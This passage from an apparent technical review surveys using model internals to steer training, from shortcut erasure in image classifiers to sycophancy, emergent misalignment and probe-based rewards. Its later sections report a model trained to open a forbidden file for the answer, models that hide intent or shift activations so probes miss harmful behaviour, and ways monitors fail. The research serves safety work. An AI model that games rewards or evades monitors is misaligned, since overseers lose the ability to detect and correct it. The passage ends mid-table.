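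Dreyer and colleagues had found a similar gap with a more direct test. They added a known shortcut to images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared that change with each estimated direction. One direction was computed from the correlation between activations and labels, which for a present-or-absent feature gives the difference of means up to scale. Its cosine similarity with the average change was over 0.9, while directions from support vector machines and several kinds of regression stayed below 0.6. Yet on most of the datasets, heatmaps made from the different directions highlighted the shortcut about equally well, so a developer could not have noticed the error from them. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes such errors to signals unrelated to the concept, which a linear classifier uses to separate the examples better.

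### Relearning along another direction

If the encoder keeps training, a direction that was accurate at first can become outdated. The penalty stops the readout from using the background along $v$, but the background still predicts the label, so the encoder can lower the task loss by encoding the background elsewhere in the representation.

A linear network shows how this happens. The encoder computes $z=Wx$, a projection $P=I-vv^\top$ removes the coordinate along $v$, and a readout $w$ produces the output. The projection stands in for a very strong penalty. Let $W_b$ be the column of $W$ that multiplies the background $x_b$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes this column by

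$$-\eta\;\mathbb{E}[e\,x_b]\;Pw.$$

Since $Pw$ has no component along $v$, the step leaves the old encoding unchanged and a new one grows in the remaining directions. Suppose $v=(1,0)$, $w=(1,1)$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\mathbb{E}[e\,x_b]=-0.5$. The step then adds $(0,\,0.05)$ to the column, and the background begins to appear in the second coordinate. The new encoding grows fastest when the background could correct many of the network's remaining errors, and it stops growing once the network fits the labels without the background.

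Fel and colleagues observed this in the bird experiment. With $v$ fixed, the difference of means for the background moved away from its original direction during training. They therefore recomputed $v$ from the same image pairs during training. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the background's influence on the output grew back each time, and accuracy dropped further after an update before recovering. The best interval depends on how fast the encoder relearns the feature, and therefore on the learning rate.

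Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing all layers up to the one where the penalty acts. This keeps the direction fixed, but it also prevents those layers from learning better features for the task.

Recomputing the direction and erasing it again can remove some of the desired features too, because the new encoding grows along $Pw$, where the readout already reads those features. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues refitted the projection at intervals of 20 steps or more, and accuracy fell to about 50% just after a new erasure, although the network could have reached 65% without the undesired feature. With intervals of 10 steps or fewer, accuracy stayed at 80%, because the network had learned to use the undesired feature through a nonlinear encoding that the projection didn't remove.

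### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The bird experiment required the shortcut to be known in advance. Fel and colleagues also used chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection to test whether a language model could find a shortcut. The task was again to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain. The training set had 1,152 X-rays, each from a different patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The researchers trained a linear readout on RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder pretrained on chest X-rays.

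They found the shortcut and corrected the readout in five steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations. This is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 12,288.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from the others.
3. For each feature, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and scored it from 0 to 10. One prompt asked whether the feature marked a tube or drain. The other never mentioned drains and asked only whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung.
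4. The features that scored at least 8 were used to rank 600 other X-rays. Within each diagnosis, the researchers paired high-ranking with low-ranking images and computed a difference of means. They could then add up to seven further directions along which the pairs differed most.
5. They trained the readout with a penalty on its reliance on these directions.

The drain prompt selected 24 features and the general prompt selected 38, with 18 in common. Besides drains, the general prompt selected features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image, and image borders.

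Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of that gap when they used a single direction computed from drain labels. When they used several directions from features the language model selected, some readouts matched or exceeded the one trained on balanced data. One possible reason is that drains differ in position and angle, so a single direction doesn't capture them all. Another is that the selected features included other shortcuts, which balancing the data by drain would not remove.

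The comparison with balanced data is imprecise. The test set had only 25 patients in each combination of diagnosis and drain, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and the standard error at 56% is about ten points. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose settings on a validation set, although they didn't give the labels to the language model.

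An accuracy of 56% in the worst group is far too low for a clinic, since guessing would give 50%. If that group is patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, the classifier misses 11 of 25 people with an untreated, life-threatening condition. If it is patients with a drain and no collapsed lung, the classifier gives 11 of 25 a false alarm. The penalty corrected much of the harm from the shortcut, but the classifier still lacked enough good evidence of the disease.

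The encoder is probably not the main limit. On He and colleagues' X-rays, a linear classifier on the same encoder distinguished X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither condition with an AUC of 0.886. The two results aren't directly comparable, because AUC does not depend on a decision threshold and He and colleagues had thousands of training images and labels from experts. But they suggest that more data, better labels or a better threshold could help more than a stronger penalty.

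### Rules that apply only in context

Sometimes a feature is undesired only when something better is available. Fel and colleagues express such rules by switching each penalty on or off with a second feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \mathbb{1}(c_k>0)\;\nu(z,v_k)^2\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(c_k>0)$ is 1 when context feature $k$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $v_k$ is the direction that the readout should ignore in that context. They trained a readout to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue in photographs that show it and by the ears in the rest. A sparse autoencoder with 300 features supplied both the contexts and the penalised directions, so nobody had to mark tongues or ears in the photographs. Heatmaps of the trained readout concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't.

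They checked similar rules on golf balls by covering parts of the image. One readout was trained to rely on the tee if there was one, and otherwise on the ball. In photographs with a tee, covering the tee lowered its score for "golf ball" by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the score by about half, and covering the tee did not lower it. The method worked equally well for a rule that few developers would want, "rely on the watermark if there is one". Covering the watermark lowered the score by about 33%, compared with 6% for covering the ball.

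## Steering the fine-tuning of language models with internal features

In the image experiments, the undesired feature was a property of the input, such as the background of a photograph, but in a language model it is often a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers can find a concept direction for a behaviour too, by comparing activations on responses that show the behaviour with activations on responses that don't.

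After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference training, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with a high reward more probable.

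### Removing or adding a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The model then gave misaligned responses to 40% of general test prompts, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

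Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to prevent such side effects. The method projects the undesired direction out of a layer's activations during training, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening that direction. The developer removes the projection after training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a related experiment on ClinicalBERT, a small model for medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The effect therefore depended on which features were blocked, not just on general regularisation.

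Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds an undesired direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning. The direction is a persona vector, the difference between the model's mean activations when it shows a character trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. An automatic procedure can build such a vector from a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

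A model with one number shows why adding the trait can prevent the model from learning it. Let $b$ be the level of the trait that the weights produce, let $c$ be the amount that steering adds, and suppose that the training examples show the trait at level 1. The loss is

$$(b+c-1)^2.$$

Without steering, training raises $b$ from 0 to 1. Adding the vector during training ($c=1$) makes the loss zero from the start, so $b$ stays at 0 and the trait is absent once the developer stops adding the vector. Subtracting the vector during training ($c=-1$) would raise $b$ to 2 and make the trait stronger. Ablation does not reduce the loss, so training can still lower it by encoding the trait along another direction.

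In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) raised the rate of that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained after fine-tuning with the strongest steering they tried. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on the hallucination examples, without and with steering.

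| Model | Sycophancy with steering (%) | Hallucination with steering (%) | Successful harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

Steering only partly prevented the traits, and it changed refusals far more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination examples had weakened refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. With the sycophancy vector, the changes in refusals were smaller and inconsistent. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these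 effects. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Penalising the features behind emergent misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method uses a penalty and selects its features by their effects on behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it becomes misaligned, and find the sparse autoencoder features whose average activation changed most.
2. Add each feature to the original model's activations and subtract it from the misaligned model's. Keep features that cause misalignment in the first case and reduce it in the second.
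3. Rank the remaining features by how strongly they affect behaviour before the responses become incoherent, and keep the best 20.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with a penalty on these features.

For a feature $k$ that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is the feature's activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises the feature above its original level. For features that fall with misalignment, the two activations change places.

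With $\lambda=1{,}000$, misalignment fell from 40% to 21%. With $\lambda=100{,}000$, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of responses were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalised one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no increase in incoherence. Penalising the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment from other kinds of harmful training data, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. Across six domains, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The training task was to give bad advice, and performance on it fell by about 4%. The model had to keep this behaviour in one domain without spreading it to others.

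Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that their penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did for the same performance on the training task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that preventative steering makes the narrow task harder to learn.

These results come from one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes in those layers were not necessary. A new search in the penalised layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. The bird classifier in Fel and colleagues' experiment similarly relearned to use the background when the penalised direction stayed fixed.

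### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

For a prompt with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the model before DPO, and $\beta$ sets the scale. This is the logistic loss of the two-feature bird model, with $m$ as the margin. Any feature that separates preferred from rejected responses can increase the margin, whether or not the developer wants the model to learn it.

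*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model family whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as a claim that an expert disagrees. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it.

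The preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and in only 11 pairs did the user correct a fact. Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to the models that had written the responses. In about half of the 260,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often. The reward that best explains these preferences is

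$$\log\frac{p_{\text{32B}}(y)}{p_{\text{0.6B}}(y)},$$

which is high for any response that the larger model is more likely to write. Training therefore makes the student resemble the larger model even in behaviours that none of the pairs show. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels in this half of the data, sycophancy fell to 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels. Across 15 student models, the log-ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

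Filtering works poorly when the signal is spread across so many examples. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that a probe-based method linked most closely to sycophancy, but the behaviour remained. They estimate that 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data without reducing the sycophancy.

Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment and tried to change what the model learned from the same data. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and more of the sycophantic responses were rejected than preferred. Using their own probe to remove 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy from the model before DPO and penalised the preference margin's reliance on that direction, measured by gradient times input.

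With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was close to that of the ordinary DPO model. Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results. Filtering, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and prompting for sycophancy during training were no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy because the model learns less overall. The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1.

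Whether the penalty worked depended on its form. The shuffle penalty, which was the most accurate at the middle layer of the bird classifier, did not work here. Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed methods need individual examples that show the behaviour, while gradient-times-input changes the direction of the weight updates. They did not test this explanation separately, so a developer would have to try several forms.

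A low score on this test is not always good. The test uses only questions the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its mind would score 0%, even though it would ignore users who point out real mistakes. A developer who controls the data can also reduce the problem at its source. Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by drawing responses from a large pool of models. Training on the half of OLMo 3's preference data that came from such a pool produced less than half of the increase.

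### Tracing preference data with internal features

The sycophancy experiment began with a known problem. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead used internal features to predict what a preference dataset would teach. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. After grouping similar features and similar examples, they computed

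$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{inside the group}]-\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{outside it}],$$

where $u$ is positive if a feature appears more in the preferred response and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. Subtracting the second average removes general differences, such as preferred responses being longer. A large $\Delta$ predicts that training will strengthen the feature for that group.

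They then ran DPO and measured how the features changed in the model's responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variation when the groups came from the content of the responses, and 58% when they came from the prompts. Some prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which partly explains the weaker result.

The method also revealed examples in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. Models trained on Dolci did become more compliant with such requests. In its September 2026 account of the work, Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, also describes a change that no ordinary safety test would have looked for. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and preference training made the model more willing to write it.

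Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to correct such effects.

| Correction | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes examples or single words that carry the feature | Reduced excessive formatting, but worked less well for broad traits |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt during training that asks for the undesired behaviour | Did not consistently restore refusals |
| Activation steering | Moves activations along the feature's direction during training | Restored refusals better when applied to the rejected response |
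| Reward shaping | Subtracts the feature's score from the reward | Most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |

Reward shaping replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda s$, where $s$ is the score of an undesired feature. Reversing the sign encourages a desired feature instead. In one experiment, this made a model more playful, but its accuracy fell steadily as the shaping strength increased.

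Corrections often also affected related features. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had a smaller overall effect.

They also tried to correct four behaviours they had found through the prompt groups: flattering users who propose physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions, and inventing links to sensitive resources. All four decreased on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The model already scored high on broader tests of sycophancy before DPO, and reward shaping only brought its score back down to roughly that level. A feature can therefore help a developer find a problem in the data even when it isn't precise enough to correct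 the problem.

Ai2's openness allowed the team to retrain the model with a correction and compare it with the official version. The team worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers also carried out the sycophancy experiment and the two reinforcement learning studies below, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Rewarding factual corrections

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, which can be expensive for a goal such as factual accuracy. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used detectors that read a model's activations to reduce factual errors in Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 12 billion parameters. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, label claims and corrections, and trained the detectors to imitate those labels. The system then worked in four steps:

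1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question, and one detector finds the individual claims in it.
2. A second detector estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. For each suspicious claim, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
4. A third or fourth detector, depending on the choice, scores the retraction or correction. This score, multiplied by ratings of clarity and relevance, is the reward.

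The reward came from detectors that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search throughout.

The complete system made 58% fewer factual errors than the original model. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it accounted for 35 of these 58 percentage points and also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Without the detectors, the trained model would therefore make only 10% fewer errors. The complete system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim and used the detectors to choose among them.

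Prasad and colleagues checked that the model had not just become vaguer. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In the final system, the detectors caught only 56% of false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its judgements could have affected both the training and the test. The researchers audited its labels by hand to reduce this risk.

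Reinforcement learning can also use internal directions to steer the model's training responses rather than to compute the reward. *VSPO* (2026) adds steering vectors while the model generates these responses, so that they vary in the chosen behaviour and training can reinforce the desired ones.

### Penalising the use of a forbidden file

A reward can also favour an undesired behaviour. Fel and colleagues created such a case with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to play it using files on a computer. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the model had instructions not to open it. The model could also earn the full reward honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

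A model that solved the puzzle after $n$ attempts received the reward

$$r=0.8+\frac{0.2}{n},$$

and a model that failed received zero. Training used GRPO, a method that generates several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Within ten updates, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00, and honest solving fell to zero.

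To counter this, Fel and colleagues computed a concept direction for cheating. One version came from a probe trained on permitted and forbidden file accesses, and another was the difference of means between correct and cheating solutions to general programming tasks. They scored each attempt by its highest activation along the direction, standardised the scores within a group of 32 attempts, and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward. With the penalty at full strength, a cheating attempt that solves the puzzle at once and scores one standard deviation above average receives a reward of 0.6, while an honest attempt that also succeeds at once but scores one standard deviation below average receives 1.4.

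With this penalty, the model almost entirely stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions rose to 0.96–0.98. A penalty along a random direction had no such effect. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs. This may be because removal gives the model no signal against cheating, whereas the penalty lowers the score of cheating attempts below the group's average.

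The researchers then tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess in this way.

| Training on Countdown | Chess attempts that opened the file | Honest chess solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With a penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
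| With a penalty from a separate frozen model | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

The transfer suggests that the models learned more than to avoid one file name, although the two tasks are similar because in both the model cheats by opening a file that the prompt forbids. Simple software could detect that without reading activations, and a plain penalty for opening the file would have been a useful comparison. Internal detectors are more useful when cheating is hard to recognise from the model's behaviour. The honest route in Countdown was also easy to learn, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model must give up much of its reward to be honest.

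In their language experiments, Fel and colleagues used models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They say it is an open question whether their results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

### Building named concepts into a model from the start

All these methods look for features in a model that has already learned its own representation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to use named concepts from the beginning. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts by extracting tags from millions of documents and merging those with similar meanings. Software then labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with these concepts.

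The model has a concept module between its main layers and its output. In simplified form, the module writes the final representation as a sum of named concepts and a remainder:

$$h=\sum_k c_k e_k+u.$$

Here $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, and $u$ contains whatever the named concepts don't cover. The score for the next token $y$ is the product of $h$ with that token's output weights $W_y$, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept and a remainder:

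$$\langle h,W_y\rangle=\sum_k c_k\langle e_k,W_y\rangle+\langle u,W_y\rangle.$$

Learning to predict the concepts resembles training an auxiliary branch, but the model's output passes through the concepts, so changing $c_k$ changes the output by a known amount. A developer can lower a concept's strength without retraining.

The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues measured its effect on performance by training smaller models with and without it, using amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of a thousand. The module caused a small loss of performance that did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score came within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap reflects both the concepts and the smaller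 amount of training, so comparing the smaller models with and without the module gives a better estimate of how much the concepts reduce performance.

A developer can edit only the concepts in the library. If a behaviour such as sycophancy has no matching concept, or the model encodes part of it in the remainder $u$, lowering a concept's strength will not fully remove the behaviour.

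## Whether a penalised feature can still be detected after training

Several methods train language models on the score of a detector that reads the model's activations. After training, a developer would like to use the same detector to check that the undesired behaviour is gone. But a low score can mean either that the behaviour has stopped or that the detector can no longer detect it.

### The dispute over training on internals

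In March 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train a model on what an oversight tool reads. Training favours any change that lowers the tool's score, whether the model stops misbehaving or continues in a form that the tool misses. If evading the tool is easier to learn, the model keeps misbehaving undetected. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

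Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). The post responds partly to criticism of Goodfire, which aims to shape what a model learns from each example with interpretability. Nanda argues that some properties are easier to specify through activations than through outputs, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. All training also optimises an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Developers accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for activations. How reliable each measure remains during training is an empirical question.

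Nanda also expects the risk to depend on what else the model could learn. If the model can do a task well only by defeating the detector, the detector must be very robust. If it can also do the task in the desired way, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning the desired solution.

Nanda considers the strongest objection to be that interpretability should serve as a test set, which developers keep out of training so that it gives an unbiased check. Commenters on the post argue that an auditor can still examine the reasoning and activations of a model trained only on its outputs, but that if developers train on activations, an auditor who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model has improved or its activations now hide the problem. One commenter expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides behaviour, and thinks the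 burden of proof should be the other way round. Nanda replies that interpretability is a collection of tools, some of which may keep working when others fail, and that nobody has yet shown it to be a reliable test set.

They also disagree about how urgent the issue is. Nanda thinks the necessary changes to companies' training software are too troublesome for near-term use, whereas one commenter estimates they would take a few days.

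Nanda worries that refitting a probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, might produce a model on which probes do not work. After training against a fixed probe, a developer could probably still fit a new one that works.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a feature is still detectable depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original detector to change than the one before.

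| Level | Detector after training | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | A feature that the original probe can still read |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A feature that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | A feature encoded in combinations of activations |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | A feature that is easier to read elsewhere in the model |
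| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Signs of the feature in the text or image, but not in the trained model's activations |

After Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at a middle layer of the bird classifier during training, the original direction had an AUC of 0.44 for detecting the background, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe on the same layer still had an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A developer who had tried only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the background could no longer be detected.

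A single unit of a network can create this kind of encoding. Let $a$ be a desired feature and $b$ an undesired one, each $+1$ or $-1$ and independent of the other. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For the input $a+b$, its output is

$$\max(0,\,a+b)=\tfrac12\,(1+a+b+ab).$$

Linear erasure can remove the term $b$ but leaves the product $ab$, which is uncorrelated with $b$, so a linear probe cannot use it to detect $b$. But multiplying $ab$ by $a$ recovers $b$, and later layers can approximate that multiplication.

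Under Fel and colleagues' reliance penalties, the feature remained much more detectable at the same middle layer, where the original direction kept an AUC of 0.98 to 1.0. At the last layer, the plain gradient penalty kept the AUC near 1.0, but with the most accurate penalties, both the original direction and a new nonlinear probe fell towards chance, which suggests that the encoder had stopped representing the background. In the sycophancy experiment, the AUC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

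A model can often reduce a penalty for relying on a feature without changing how it encodes that feature. Training the model to lower a detector's score can act more directly on the encoding.

### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this kind of training with probes as the only signal for better behaviour. They used two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B from which a tool had removed the tendency to refuse. They first fitted a probe to activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then repeated four steps:

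1. The model writes answers to harmful and harmless prompts.
2. The probe gives each token of the answers a score $z$, which is positive if the activations look harmful.
3. Training lowers the loss $\max(0,\,1+z)$, with gradients passing through the probe into the model. A second term keeps the model's responses to ordinary instructions close to the original ones.
4. The probe either stays frozen or trains further on the labelled answers, using the model's current activations.

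With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted towards the harmless side. For example, if the two groups had average scores of $+2$ and $-2$, a shift of $-4$ would move them to $-2$ and $-6$. The probe would then miss most of the harmful answers, but the groups would be as far apart as before, so a new probe could easily separate them.

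Updating the probe after every step prevented this escape, and harmfulness fell substantially. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the changing activations.

The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. Libon and colleagues tested the model on 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, any of which could flag an answer. Its general ability changed little. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the improvement is clear but the ranking of the probe types is less certain.

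Newly fitted linear probes worked about as well after training as before. For harmfulness, their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Harmfulness was similarly detectable when the training probe had stayed frozen, as Nanda had expected. But updating the probe did not cause the damage Nanda feared, at least over 50 training steps. When Libon and colleagues instead fitted a new probe after every step, harmfulness became harder to detect at some later layers.

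Nanda's concern could still come true. Fel and colleagues saw it happen in a small simulated network, which relearned an erased feature in a nonlinear form. When they refitted the erased direction at least once every 10 steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%.

Preserving a probe's performance also has limited value if the probe was poor to begin with. On the prompts that test honesty under pressure, the AUC for detecting dishonesty was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

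The harmfulness loss penalises harmful activations without specifying a good answer, so the selected models rarely refused explicitly (at most 1% of answers). When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model instead gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Other answers appeared to comply but contained no usable instructions, and many were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. The honesty training did not have this problem. For example, when asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the model answered coherently and rejected the premise.

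### Passing gradients through the detector

Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that a model writes the response $\tau$, and let $q(\tau)$ be the detector's score for it. If the detector reads the model's own activations, both depend on the model's weights $\theta$. By the product rule, the gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\,q(\tau)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(\tau)+\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta q(\tau).$$

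The first sum changes how often the model writes each response, and the second changes a response's score without changing its text. If half of a model's responses are harmful, and the detector scores these 1 and the others 0, the average score is 0.5. Training could halve this average by making the model write half as many harmful responses, or by changing its activations so that each harmful response scores 0.5. When the score is only a reward, training uses only the first sum.

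Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in the Countdown game and on harmful requests, reusing Libon and colleagues' data for the harmful requests. In Countdown, where both kinds of training stopped the model from opening the forbidden file, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted file accesses. For harmfulness, they measured AUC. The last column shows how well a new linear probe worked after training with gradients through the score.

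| Task | Original probe before training | Original probe, gradients through the score | Original probe, score only as a reward | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

A shift of all activations, like the one Libon and colleagues found, could explain part of the drop on Countdown, because it moves answers across the probe's fixed threshold. It cannot explain the drop in AUC, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. Updating the probe during training did not prevent the original probe's performance from dropping either.

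In a further test to isolate the effect of the gradients, Fel and colleagues started with a penalty that reached the model only through its word probabilities, then added the loss on the model's activations. With this addition, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.67 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 without it. On Llama it was 0.74 instead of 0.84.

They also computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original model, using a difference-of-means direction. A given text then gets the same score throughout training, so the model can improve its reward only by writing different text. With a frozen probe on the model being trained, the same text's score can change. The table compares this method with training through an updated probe. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Mistral and the second for Llama.

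| Training | Harmfulness score | Safe requests answered (%) | AUC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98, 98 | 0.87, 0.87 |
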